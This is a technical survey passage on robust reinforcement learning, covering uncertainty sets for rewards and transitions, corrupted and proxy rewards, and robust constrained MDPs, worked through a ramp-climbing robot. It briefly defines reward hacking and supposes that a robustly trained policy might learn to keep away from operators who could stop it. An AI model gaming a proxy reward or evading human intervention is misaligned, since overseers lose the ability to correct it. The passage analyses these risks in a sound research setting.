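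Exploration seems to partly explain the improvement without interference, which is unexpected because guarding against the worst case should normally reduce performance in that setting. When the agent collected its data without the adversary but still learned from the robust objective, action replacement no longer helped, though shifting actions still did. On the hopping robot, action replacement also beat the baseline without any added exploration noise. The adversary's bad actions apparently exposed the agent to situations it would otherwise have missed.

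Another result contradicts the theory. Training the adversary more often than the agent made performance worse, although it should lead to the same policy because the order of commitment doesn't matter for action replacement. This may be because the agent received fewer updates in that comparison.

These tests used random noise and changed masses, so they show that the policies cope with moderate disturbances but don't establish that their worst-case values are high. In the later comparison by Zhai and colleagues, a method that altered the agent's actions did poorly. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) suggest a possible cause in *RRLS*, a set of standard tests for robust reinforcement learning. When both sides learn by small steps, they can settle at a point where no small step helps either side, even though the agent's policy doesn't solve the worst-case problem.

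### Three problems with one name

"Reward uncertainty" can mean three things:

- The engineers know only a range for the true reward, perhaps because a client has not yet agreed a price.
- The true reward is definite, but something corrupts the signal while the agent learns.
- The signal is accurate, but the reward the engineers specified is a poor proxy for what they want.

They need different remedies, and a guarantee for one may be worthless for another.

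### A true reward that lies in a set

Suppose the reward for a successful fast climb on the dry ramp is between 6 and 10. The worst-case expected reward for going fast is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the robot should go slow and get a reward of 7. It should go fast only if the reward for success is certain to be at least about 7.8.

If each state-action pair has its own range, the adversary picks the lowest reward in every range, so the robust problem is an ordinary MDP with pessimistic rewards. If every range extends ε below the nominal reward, every policy's value falls by ε/(1 − γ) and the best policy stays the same. Uncertainty about rewards therefore makes the robot cautious only where it affects some actions more than others. For example, if the expected rewards for both speeds on the dry ramp may be overestimated by up to 3, the robot is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 6 for going fast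 and 4 for going slow, so it still goes fast.

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, use separate uncertainty sets for rewards and transitions. Their robust Bellman equation adds the lowest expected reward over the first set to the lowest discounted future value over the second. This suits errors with separate causes, but it would be too pessimistic for action replacement, where one wrong action determines both the reward and the transition.

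They apply the equation to Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates possible futures as a branching tree. They prove that the error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, the same rate as for the ordinary method. In two small test problems, a gambling game and a walk across a frozen lake, the robust planner performed better than the ordinary one when the model was wrong.

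Iyengar's definition puts all the ambiguity into the transition probabilities and treats the rewards as known. It can still represent uncertain rewards, because the reward r(s, a, s′) may depend on the next state. Engineers can split "the top of the ramp" into two states, one with a reward of 6 and one with a reward of 10. Uncertainty about the reward then becomes uncertainty about the probability of reaching each state. The adversary sends every successful climb to the state with a reward of 6, so the value of going fast is again 5.4.

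This device doesn't help when rewards in different places share a cause. Suppose a client will pay a robot 16 in total for delivering two parcels. The robot doesn't know how the client will split the payment, only that each parcel will earn between 6 and 10. Delivering both earns 16 for certain, but a rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary choose 6 for each parcel. The worst-case total is then 12, so the robot would reject this job in favor of any other that pays 13.

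The technique also assumes that the agent learns what reward it has earned, since it observes which state it has reached. This is reasonable when the reward depends on a price, but not when it depends on a purpose that nobody has written down, because a robot that reaches the top of the ramp doesn't learn whether its designers are satisfied.

### Why regularised policies are robust to some rewards

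Many learning methods add a bonus for randomness, usually the policy's entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), and others subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Designers often use these terms, called regularisers, to keep an agent exploring or to stabilise its learning. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work showed both kinds of regularised problem are also worst-case problems over a set of rewards. Zouitine and colleagues credit Derman and colleagues with a general equivalence between robustness and regularisation.

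A single decision is enough to derive the result. Let π₀ be a reference policy that gives every action some probability. The adversary subtracts u(a) from the reward of each action, subject to

Σ over a of π₀(a) · exp( u(a)/τ ) ≤ 1,

where τ is a positive number that sets the adversary's strength. The adversary may lower some rewards and raise others, and it wants the expected loss Σ π(a) u(a) to be as large as possible. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

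Σ π(a) · ln( π₀(a) exp(u(a)/τ) / π(a) ) ≤ ln( Σ π₀(a) exp(u(a)/τ) ) ≤ 0.

Rearranging gives Σ π(a) u(a) ≤ τ D(π ‖ π₀), where D is the relative entropy. The adversary reaches this limit by choosing u(a) = τ ln( π(a)/π₀(a) ), which lowers the reward of any action that the policy takes more often than the reference policy does. The worst-case expected reward is therefore

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ D(π ‖ π₀).

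If π₀ chooses among n actions with equal probability, D equals ln n − H(π). Apart from the constant τ ln n, the objective is then the ordinary expected reward plus an entropy bonus of τ H(π). The result also holds for longer tasks if the adversary faces the same limit separately in every state, because changing the rewards doesn't change which states the agent visits.

The dry ramp with τ = 2 shows the effect.

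| Policy | Nominal expected reward | Worst case over the set |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 9 | 7.6 |
| Fast 73 per cent of the time | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Always slow | 7 | 5.6 |

The middle policy is the best for this set. The adversary responds to it by lowering the reward for fast and raising the reward for slow until both are about 8.2, so the robot does about equally well with either.

However, the regulariser determines the set, which may not be the one the engineers are worried about. With an entropy bonus of any size, the robot still goes fast more than half the time, because going fast has the higher nominal reward. If the reward for success may be only 6, the robot should never go fast. The result also does not extend to other kinds of error. For example, SAC includes an entropy bonus, yet false observations ruined its performance on the running robot.

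### Rewards that rank policies alike

Liu and colleagues object that the usual reward sets contain many functions that differ on paper but rank all policies in the same order. One source of such functions is potential-based shaping, which adds

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition, where Φ assigns a number to every state. Over a whole run, each state's contribution cancels against that of the next, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy with the same starting state gains or loses the same amount.

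In theory, these differences don't affect the adversary's search, but in practice the adversary works with noisy estimates and can drift among equivalent rewards without finding a more harmful one. Liu and colleagues therefore keep only one reward from each group of equivalents. For the entropy and relative-entropy sets, this means reshaping the nominal reward once and then using an ordinary regularised method. They report higher returns and faster learning than with other robust methods in all their test environments, and smaller losses when they changed the rewards.

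Liu and colleagues also prove that removing the duplicates leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged, provided the shaping adds nothing to the total value. To see why this condition matters, suppose the reward is either A, under which fast earns 9 and slow 7, or B, under which fast earns 5 and slow 7. The worst cases are 5 for fast and 7 for slow, so the robot should go slow. Now add 3 to both rewards under B. Slow is still better under B by the same margin, but the worst cases are now 8 for fast and 7 for slow, so the robot should go fast. Rewards that rank policies the same way are therefore not interchangeable in a worst-case problem. Liu and colleagues enforce the condition during training with an extra penalty.

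### A corrupted signal

Xu and colleagues describe attacks that distort the reward at each time step so that the agent learns a bad policy. A broken sensor can also distort the reward. If the sensor at the top of the dry ramp misses a quarter of all successful fast climbs, going fast appears to earn 6.75 points instead of 9. The robot then learns to go slow and earns 2 points less on every later climb.

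When rewards are corrupted, the agent learns from the false reward, but its policy is judged by the true one. Unlike false observations, false rewards have no effect after training unless the agent keeps learning, because a finished policy needs observations at every step but no longer uses the reward. Random reward errors that average out to zero do little lasting harm, since the robot only needs more climbs to average them out.

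Worst-case planning has limited use against systematic corruption. Suppose the engineers know only that each action's recorded average reward is within d of its true average. The policy with the best guarantee chooses the action with the highest recorded average, just as an ordinary learner would, and it may fall short of the best action by up to 2d. To do better, the engineers need some uncorrupted data, or at least some knowledge of which records are less reliable.

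### A poor proxy

Suppose the robot carries cargo, and the engineers give it a reward of 10 for crossing a light barrier at the top of the ramp. They assume that a robot that reaches the top has delivered its cargo. This is true on slow climbs, but half the cargo falls off on fast ones. Going fast still earns the specified reward of 9, but is really worth only 4.5. More data won't correct this, because the light barrier works perfectly. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high specified reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

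People's goals may not be sums of rewards. For instance, they may want an agent to visit as many different places as possible, which depends on its whole pattern of behaviour. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, define a worst case over such goals. Their uncertainty set contains every goal whose parameters lie within a chosen distance of the specified ones, and reward sets are a special case. They tested their algorithms on exploration and on the safety training of a language model, and learning converged as their theory predicted. This shows that the problem can be solved in practice, but not that the set contains what people want.

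(They also list Morimoto and Doya's 2005 article among studies of worst-case rewards, although its adversary disturbs the dynamics and leaves the task's reward alone.)

One way to choose a set for a proxy is to trust it only on behaviour that people have already observed. Let π₀ now be the policy they watched, and let u(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the worth of action a. Suppose these errors are small on average under π₀:

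Σ π₀(a) u(a)² ≤ ε².

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a new policy π can then lose at most ε √( Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) ) compared with its specified reward. This maximum loss is smallest when π equals π₀ and grows as π differs more from π₀. The guarantees below assume that the engineers watched a robot that went fast on 10 per cent of its climbs, and that ε is 1.

| Policy | Specified reward | Guarantee |
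|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 9 | 5.8 |
| Always slow | 7 | 5.9 |
| Fast 10 per cent of the time, as observed | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Fast 32.5 per cent of the time | 7.65 | 6.4 |

The last policy has the best guarantee. It uses the proxy to improve on the observed behaviour but falls well short of going fast every time. If the engineers had never seen a fast climb, the possible loss from going fast would be unlimited and the robot would never try it. Iyengar's relative-entropy sets have the opposite effect because they rule out unrecorded failures.

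The guarantee still depends on ε being large enough for the set to include the true reward. In the cargo example, the proxy overstates the value of a fast climb by 4.5, so ε must be at least 1.42. With ε = 1, the true reward is outside the set, and the policy in the last row actually earns 6.2, less than the guaranteed 6.4.

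## Uncertainty in everything the agent receives

Each definition so far deals with one kind of error, but a real robot may have worn tyres and a faulty moisture sensor at the same time. Researchers have tried to cover the different errors with one definition in three works: surveys by Xu and colleagues (2022) and by Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), and *Robust Gymnasium* by Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), a collection of standard tests. The definitions differ in which errors they include and in whether robustness requires a good result in the worst case.

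### How researchers classify the errors

Moos and colleagues sort robust methods by what the adversary controls during training:

- the transition probabilities, as in Iyengar's definition,
- a disturbing force, as in Morimoto and Doya's,
- the agent's action, as in the two definitions by Tessler and colleagues,
- the agent's observations, as in the state-adversarial MDP.

This classifies training methods, not the faults a robot may meet. Engineers worried about worn tyres could let the adversary lower the success probabilities, push against the wheels or weaken the motor commands, and each choice leads to a different guarantee.

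*Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) groups uncertain rewards with uncertain transitions as "model uncertainty", and treats disturbed observations and attacks on the agent's choice of action as two separate problems. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) uses the same four categories as Xu and colleagues: state, action, reward and transition.

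| What goes wrong | Moos and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities differ | Transition | Transition | Environment |
| A force acts on the system | Disturbance | No heading of its own | Environment |
| The system carries out another action | Action | Action | Action |
| The agent sees a false state | Observation | State | Observation |
| The true reward differs | None | Reward | Environment |
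| The agent sees a false reward | None | Reward | Observation |

Only Gu and colleagues distinguish between the last two rows, even though a client who pays less than expected and a broken reward sensor need different remedies.

Moos and colleagues define robustness in terms of uncertainty in the system's dynamics, but two of their four categories don't change the dynamics. They connect these categories to the definition by noting that an agent with distorted observations experiences the distortion as a change in the dynamics. This works only for a fixed policy, because the apparent change depends on the policy.

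### One formula, one error at a time

Xu and colleagues keep the worst-case criterion and widen what the adversary may pick:

max over π of ( min over U in 𝓕 of J(π, U) ).

J is the expected return, and the uncertain variable U can be the state, the action, the reward function or the transition function.

The formula is less general than it looks because U stands for one of these at a time. Xu and colleagues write a separate problem for each case. Only transitions and rewards share an uncertainty set, and none of the problems combines a false observation with a wrong transition probability.

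The common notation also doesn't show a difference in timing. An adversary can pick a transition function once and keep it for the whole task, but it has to pick a new false state at every step because the true state keeps changing. Engineers who use the formula must therefore still decide, for each kind of error, when the adversary chooses and what it knows. For agents that observe only part of the state, Xu and colleagues refer to robust POMDPs.

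### The 2024 definition, phrase by phrase

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez widen the definition slightly to include uncertainty in all the information the agent receives. They call a method robust if it can "cope with (or systematically mitigate the sensitivity of)" uncertainty from "all the relevant sources" in the environment while "taking into account any other information that the agent receives".

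The definition applies to methods, not to policies or decision problems. This matters because some of the information the agent receives, such as a dataset, affects which policy it learns but is not used afterward.

"Cope with" comes from the definition by Moos and colleagues, and the words in brackets go back to Iyengar. The two requirements can conflict. Suppose a fast climb on the dry ramp succeeds with a probability between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the grip. Going fast then earns between 7.5 and 9.5, while going slow always earns 7. Going slow is insensitive to the grip, but going fast always earns more. A method that minimises sensitivity would choose slow and one that copes well would presumably choose fast, but both count as robust because the two requirements are joined by "or".

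The word "all" makes the definition demanding, because a method that guards only against false observations doesn't meet it if the grip matters too. How demanding it is depends on what counts as "relevant", which the definition doesn't define. The survey's checklist for practitioners assigns this decision to the designers, who should specify how much the environment could vary while the system is in use.

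Whether the definition covers disturbed actions is less clear. An agent sends actions and doesn't receive them, so the phrase about information doesn't apply. But the definition also mentions the environment. Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors as part of its environment, and on that view a motor that ignores a command is a source of uncertainty in the environment. Sensors are also part of the environment on this view, so the definition would include uncertain observations even without the broader wording. The broader wording adds information from outside the usual loop of states, actions and rewards.

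Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe several kinds of such information:

- **Recorded runs.** An agent can simply copy an expert's demonstrations. From a non-expert's records it can learn by offline reinforcement learning, which looks for the best behaviour that the data support. If the records come from a similar environment but not the target, they recommend a robust method, because nobody knows exactly how the two differ.
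- **Simulators.** These always differ somewhat from the real system.
- **Advice** about which action to take.
- **Feedback** on what the agent has just done, such as "right" or "wrong", or a ranking of several attempts.

"Taking into account" this information can mean just using it to cope better with an uncertain environment, or also coping with errors in the information itself. The sentence before the definition supports the second, stricter reading, because it refers to uncertainty in everything the agent receives. Most of the survey's discussion of data and human help fits the first. In their section on ethics, however, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez warn that human feedback can be sparse and inaccurate and that algorithms need to be robust to this.

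### What unreliable advice and feedback do

The choice of reading matters for the ramp robot. Suppose a fast climb on the dry ramp succeeds with probability 0.9 if the robot's tyres are good and 0.6 if they are worn. A mechanic tells the robot which tyres it has, but is wrong with probability e. The robot can go fast when the mechanic reports good tyres and slow otherwise.

| Policy | Good tyres | Worn tyres | Average if half are worn |
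|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mechanic | 9 − 2e | 7 − e | 8 − 1.5e |
| Always slow | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always fast | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |

If the robot is judged by its worst case over the tyres, it should ignore a mechanic who is wrong even one time in a thousand, because following that mechanic guarantees only 6.999. If it is judged by its average, it should follow any mechanic who is wrong less than one time in three. The definition doesn't specify a criterion, so it doesn't determine whether a robust robot should follow the mechanic.

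Feedback raises a different problem, because it usually affects the reward the agent learns from. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez mention the Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into rewards. In this model, people prefer climb A to climb B with probability

exp(r_A) / ( exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) ).

If 80 per cent of answers favour a slow climb over a fast one, the slow climb's learned reward is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the evaluators press the wrong button a quarter of the time, only 65 per cent of the answers favour the slow climb, and the difference shrinks to 0.62. Random slips can't reverse the order as long as they affect fewer than half of the answers. But a systematic error can reverse it, for example because evaluators who watch from the bottom of the ramp may not see that fast climbs spill the cargo.

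Earlier definitions therefore already cover some of the errors that the "other information" can introduce. Wrong feedback produces a wrong reward, and a dataset or simulator from another environment produces wrong transition probabilities. Advice during a task works like an additional sensor, so false advice is a kind of false observation.

### Could any method fail this definition?

A critic could object that if a definition of robustness specifies neither an uncertainty set nor a criterion, no agent can be shown to fail it. If a robot crashes because of a faulty sensor, its designers can reply that sensor errors were not relevant. If it earns little reward, they can reply that it coped. A claim about a robust MDP is easier to refute. For example, the claim that a policy guarantees a return of 7 over a given uncertainty set is false if the policy's return is 6 under one member of that set.

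There are reasons for leaving the worst case and a set of transition probabilities out of the definition. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez survey three approaches to robust performance: training against an adversary, domain randomisation, and statistical measures such as CVaR. Requiring the worst case would exclude much of this work, and a set of transition probabilities could not describe a careless adviser. They offer the definition as a working one for a survey aimed partly at practitioners, and note that researchers use these terms ambiguously and that the concepts are changing fast.

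This defence justifies using the definition to decide what belongs in a survey, but not as a standard for a particular system. The survey itself needs a more precise definition for practical use. Its formal section defines a robust MDP with an uncertainty set and a worst case, and its checklist for designers includes specifying the set and maximising the lowest reward.

The definition becomes meaningful once the designers have listed the relevant sources of uncertainty. It is then stricter than definitions that each cover one error, because the method has to cope with everything on the list, possibly at the same time.

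### Two errors at once on the ramp

Guarding against each error separately may not guard against both together. Suppose half of all days are dry and the moisture sensor may be wrong up to 40 per cent of the time, in wet or dry weather. The tyres may also be worn, which could reduce the probability that a fast climb succeeds on the wet ramp from 0.5 to as low as 0.2 but leave it at 0.9 on the dry ramp. The table gives the lowest average reward in each case.

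| What may go wrong | Obey the sensor | Always slow | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 7 | Obey |
| Only the sensor | 7.2 | 7 | Obey |
| Only the tyres | 8 | 7 | Obey |
| Both | 6.6 | 7 | Slow |

The two errors together cause a loss of 1.4, while their separate losses add up to 0.8. Worn tyres look harmless on their own because a robot with a working sensor never goes fast on a wet ramp. If the sensor falsely reports "dry", the robot drives up the wet ramp fast, and worn tyres raise the penalty for that mistake from 2 to 5. Engineers who study the errors one at a time will recommend obeying the sensor in each case.

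The engineers have guarded against the union of two uncertainty sets, one in which only the sensor fails and one in which only the tyres do. The last row requires guarding against the product, which contains every combination. If the two faults can't occur together, the union is the right set, and a robot that always goes slow gives up reward unnecessarily. If frost tends to harden the rubber and fog the sensor at the same time, the combination is realistic and the union leaves it out.

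Protection against one error sometimes protects against another. A robot that allows for an error of 0.3 in the success probabilities on both ramps goes slow in all weather, so a faulty sensor can no longer affect its choice of speed. Whether this happens depends on the task, and the engineers have to examine the errors together to find out.

### Can one formalism hold every kind of error?

For a finished policy, the equations from the earlier sections fit together. Let B(s) be the set of states that the adversary may report, P(s, a) the set of possible transition distributions, and α the probability that the adversary replaces the action. The worth of carrying out action a in state s, under the most harmful transition, is

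W(s, a) = min over p in P(s, a) of Σ over s′ of p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ].

The policy's worst-case value then satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of [ (1 − α) Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) W(s, a) + α · min over b of W(s, b) ].

The adversary reports a false state, may replace the action, and then picks the transition. Each round of substitution still multiplies the largest error in the computed values by at most γ, so the computation converges. If the rewards are uncertain too, r can be set to the lowest possible reward for each transition. The equation allows every combination of state, action, transition and reward errors, so it is too pessimistic when some of them can't occur together.

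Finding the best policy is harder because the robot has to act the same way in all states that lead to the same report, so a planner can't choose the best action for each state separately. As with false observations alone, there may be no stationary policy that is best from every starting state.

This equation also leaves out errors that occur during learning. A false reward or a misleading dataset changes which policy the agent learns, but the equation takes the policy as given. To include such errors, one can treat the whole learning process as a single long policy with memory. Its observations then include rewards, recorded data and advice, so a false reward is a false observation, while the true rewards still determine the policy's value.

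The result is a robust POMDP, which can represent every error discussed so far but is the hardest of these models to solve. Before solving it, engineers have to specify which combinations of sensor faults, motor faults, worn tyres and bad advice are possible, and the formalism doesn't help them decide which to include.

### Disruptors instead of a worst case

Gu and colleagues also describe a model with room for all the usual errors, which they call a Disrupted-MDP. It adds three kinds of "disruptor" to an ordinary MDP with a fixed number of steps. At each step:

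1. The observation-disruptor turns the true state s and reward r into s̃ = D_s(s) and r̃ = D_r(r), which the agent sees.
2. The agent picks an action a on the basis of s̃.
3. The action-disruptor turns it into ã = D_a(a), which the system carries out.
4. The system moves to the next state and produces a reward. The environment-disruptor may have changed the transition probabilities and rewards from their nominal versions (P⁰, r⁰) to (P, r).

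The agent's objective is

max over π of E[ Σ over k of r_k(s_k, ã_k) ], given π and (P, r).

This formula counts the true rewards for the actions the system actually carries out, so false reward signals can mislead the agent but don't change its score. It contains no uncertainty set and no minimum. Choosing the disruptors fixes a single disturbed environment, and the aim is to do well in it on average.

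This definition therefore differs from the formula of Xu and colleagues in kind as well as scope. The robot should go fast if a disruptor draws the success probability on the dry ramp uniformly between 0.6 and 0.9 before every climb, but slow if the same range is an uncertainty set.

The objective can still be worst-case, depending on the choice of disruptor. Gu and colleagues offer four modes: random noise, adversarial disturbance, a shift in the robot's own dynamics (such as a longer torso), and an external change (such as wind, or a second robot arm that gets in the way). They describe the adversarial mode as a zero-sum game and connect it with worst cases within predefined sets. The objective in this mode would be worst-case if the adversary always found the most harmful response to the agent's policy, while the objectives in the other modes generally aren't worst-case.

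Gu and colleagues acknowledge that robustness can be measured in other ways, including CVaR and worst-case performance. In their experiments, they usually measure performance in the original, or deployment, environment.

### What the Robust-Gymnasium tests found

The Robust-Gymnasium test collection has more than sixty tasks in eleven groups, ranging from simple games to robot hands, a humanoid and teams of agents. Not every task supports every kind of disruption. Users can apply disruptors at every step or only occasionally.

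Gu and colleagues mainly use two procedures. In one, the disruptor is active during both training and testing, so the agent faces no mismatch between training and use, and the test measures how well a method learns in a disturbed environment. In the other, the disruptor is active only during testing, which is closer to what most definitions of robustness describe.

They compared ordinary methods, methods designed for robustness, and methods for safe learning and for teams. The main experiments without safety constraints were these:

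| Disruption | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on a running robot's observed state or action | PPO, SAC | Reward falls, and for PPO it falls fastest if the noise is new in testing |
| Changing gravity and wind, or changing body shape | OMPO | Reward is much lower than under constant conditions |
| Linked changes to a door or to an object the robot must lift | RSC, ATLA, DBC | RSC remains stable and is more robust than the other two |
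| Random noise on the states, actions or rewards of two cooperating agents | MAPPO, IPPO | Both decline, though less if the noise affects only some agents |

Gu and colleagues plot the returns as learning curves, typically from three to five runs, and describe the results without numerical scores, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

The third row is the most informative about methods built for one kind of error. Zhang and colleagues developed ATLA, which trains against a learned adversary, to handle false observations, but in this test the environment changed. The distance to the door varied together with the height of its handle, and the position of the object to be lifted varied together with its colour. RSC, which did better, was designed for misleading correlations like these. The result suggests that protection against false observations doesn't automatically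 carry over to other changes. It doesn't show that RSC is more robust in general, because Gu and colleagues describe no comparison of the two under false observations. They also tested the ordinary methods and the robust ones on different tasks, so the experiments don't show how much the robust methods gain over PPO or SAC.

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) compares ordinary and robust methods under disturbances in the observations, the actions and the dynamics. All the agents tolerated disturbed actions to some extent but were more vulnerable to disturbed observations and dynamics. The robust methods were not consistently much better than the ordinary ones. A method called robust may therefore not be much more robust than an ordinary one, although it may still be useful against the particular error it was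 designed for.

Some disruptions improved performance. PCRPO, a method for learning under safety constraints, did better with noise in its actions or in the safety costs it observed than without noise. Gu and colleagues also report that PPO may get more reward in a clean environment after training with noisy rewards. Tessler and colleagues had seen a similar effect from an adversary that alters actions, and suggested that action robustness may act as an implicit regulariser. These gains in ordinary performance are useful, but they don't show that the agent can withstand the disturbance.

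For the adversarial mode, Gu and colleagues used a large language model as the attacker. It receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the agent to see. On a simulated four-legged robot, this reduced PPO's reward more than uniform random noise did, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. In the published prompt, they ask the model to revise the state "slightly" and to help improve the algorithm's robustness, so the attacker is not a worst case. The prompt also gives a permitted range for the noise, from 0.2 to 0.8 in this experiment, but the example code uses the reply without checking it against that range. If some replies went beyond it, the comparison with random noise would be uneven.

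Robust-Gymnasium allows users to combine disruptors, such as a noisy sensor and a person who gets in the robot's way. But Gu and colleagues report no experiment in which different kinds of disruptor act together, and they note that only a few earlier works involve more than one. The closest case is OMPO's test with gravity and wind, though both belong to the environment. Gravity varied from one to two times its normal strength, and wind from 0.8 to 1.2. Both followed the same sine curve during training, so the robot never experienced strong gravity with weak wind. A test of this design would miss an interaction like the one between the ramp robot's sensor and its tyres, where neither fault alone changed which choice was better.

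## How robustness differs from safety and generalisation

Surveys place robust reinforcement learning in different fields. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) lists robust MDPs among the methods of safe reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation. Both choices make sense, since a robot that fails on worn tyres may hurt somebody and has also failed in an unfamiliar environment. But a policy can have one of robustness, safety and generalisation without the other two.

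### Safety as a limit on costs

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". These requirements can apply during learning, after deployment, or both. Robust MDPs fit the part of the definition about reasonable performance. According to Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, recent work more often focuses on safety constraints.

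The usual model for this is the constrained MDP, an ordinary MDP with one or more cost functions c, each with a limit d. The agent solves

max over π of E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], subject to E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ] ≤ d for every cost function.

Suppose that each time the ramp robot slides back, it causes damage with a cost of 1, and that the average cost per climb may not exceed 0.05. On the dry ramp, a fast climb fails one time in ten, so the robot may go fast on at most half of its climbs. Going fast on half of them earns 8 on average, compared with 9 for always going fast. The best policy within the limit chooses the robot's speed at random, whereas an ordinary MDP never requires a random policy.

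Engineers could instead subtract a penalty λ from the reward for each slide. The robot would then always go fast if λ were below 20 and always go slow if it were above 20, so no fixed penalty makes the half-and-half policy uniquely optimal. Xu and colleagues describe methods that adjust λ during training, raising it when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under.

A limit on the expected cost treats a scratch with a cost of 1 every ten climbs the same as a crash with a cost of 100 every thousand climbs. Xu and colleagues also describe a stricter version in which the cost must stay under the limit at every step. Under that rule the robot could never go fast, because any slide would break the limit.

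They also distinguish safe deployment, where only the finished policy must respect the limit, from safe exploration, where every policy the agent tries while learning must respect it too. Singh and colleagues were concerned with exploration when they used the word "robust" in 1993.

### Four senses of "safe"

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe" in the literature:

- **Consistent performance:** the agent does well under various conditions.
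- **Safety constraints:** the agent keeps within limits that the system's designers set.
- **The true objective:** the reward matches what people actually want.
- **Human intervention:** people can interrupt the agent, for example with an emergency stop.

They note that consistent performance is similar to robustness. The other three are different requirements. Robustness doesn't ensure the right objective. For example, a robot can have a high worst-case return under a reward that ignores spilled cargo.

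Robustness could conflict with human intervention. An operator who stops a robot's motor affects the robot much like the adversary in Tessler and colleagues' work, which replaces the agent's action. A policy trained to keep earning reward despite such interference might learn to keep the robot away from places where an operator could stop it.

Their own definition of safe reinforcement learning reuses García and Fernández's wording and adds the right objective and a mechanism for human intervention. They say it also covers robust reinforcement learning and use it as their working definition for both.

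### A robust policy that is unsafe, and a safe one that is fragile

The dry ramp is enough to test this claim. Suppose a fast climb succeeds with probability 0.9 in the nominal model, the true probability may differ from this by up to 0.1, and the limit is still 0.05 slides per climb.

| Problem the robot solves | Share of fast climbs | Nominal reward | Nominal slides | Worst-case reward | Worst-case slides |
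|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP | 100% | 9 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Constrained MDP | 50% | 8 | 0.05 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Robust constrained MDP | 25% | 7.5 | 0.025 | 7.25 | 0.05 |

The robust policy has the best possible guarantee, a reward of 8, but it slides back twice as often as the limit allows even if the nominal model is right. Whether it counts as safe depends on how the "and/or" in the definition is read. If reasonable performance is enough, the policy counts as safe despite breaking its safety limit. If the policy must also respect the constraints, the definition excludes it. Requiring a mechanism for intervention excludes other robust methods too, since solving a robust MDP doesn't produce an emergency stop.

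The constrained policy exactly meets its limit in the nominal model. If the tyres wear and the success probability falls to 0.8, it slides back twice as often as allowed. This case supports Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez better, because their definition mentions constraints during deployment, and a policy that exceeds its limit on real tyres violates them. In that sense a safe policy has to be robust. But the constrained MDP contains only one transition function, so a policy can satisfy the formula without meeting the definition in words.

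The same failure occurs in larger problems. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals. Policies that satisfied their constraints on the training patients often violated safety requirements on new patients, whose bodies absorb and respond to insulin differently. The problem appeared across types of diabetes, age groups and families of algorithms.

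### Robust constrained MDPs

A robust constrained MDP requires the policy to meet its cost limits under every model in the uncertainty set 𝒰. Among the policies that do, it selects the one with the highest worst-case return:

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒰 of the expected return ), subject to ( max over P in 𝒰 of the expected cost ) ≤ d.

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) combined the two models in this way. As *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) points out, the problem becomes a robust MDP if there are no constraints and a constrained MDP if the set contains only one model. The last row of the table gives its solution for the ramp. The robot may go fast on only a quarter of its climbs, because it has to allow for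 one slide in five.

On the ramp, the lowest success probability is the worst case for both reward and cost. In other problems, the model that gives the worst reward can differ from the one that gives the worst cost. Suppose a robot would receive a reward of 10 and cause 0.3 damage with a strong motor, but receive 6 and cause 0.1 with a weak one. The worst-case reward is then 6 and the worst-case damage is 0.3. Each guarantee is correct, although neither motor produces both values.

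The standard way of folding a constraint into the reward is to subtract a penalty and then solve an ordinary robust MDP, which is a different problem from combining the two worst cases. With a penalty of 10 per unit of damage, combining the two worst cases gives 6 − 3 = 3. Subtracting the penalty first gives 5, because the adversary has to pick one motor.

Xu and colleagues cite a proof that constrained MDPs have strong duality under mild assumptions, meaning that replacing the constraint with the best penalty gives the same optimal value. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proposes a method for robust constrained MDPs that doesn't rely on strong duality. An earlier method, in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adjusts penalties and provably converges to a policy that meets the constraints.

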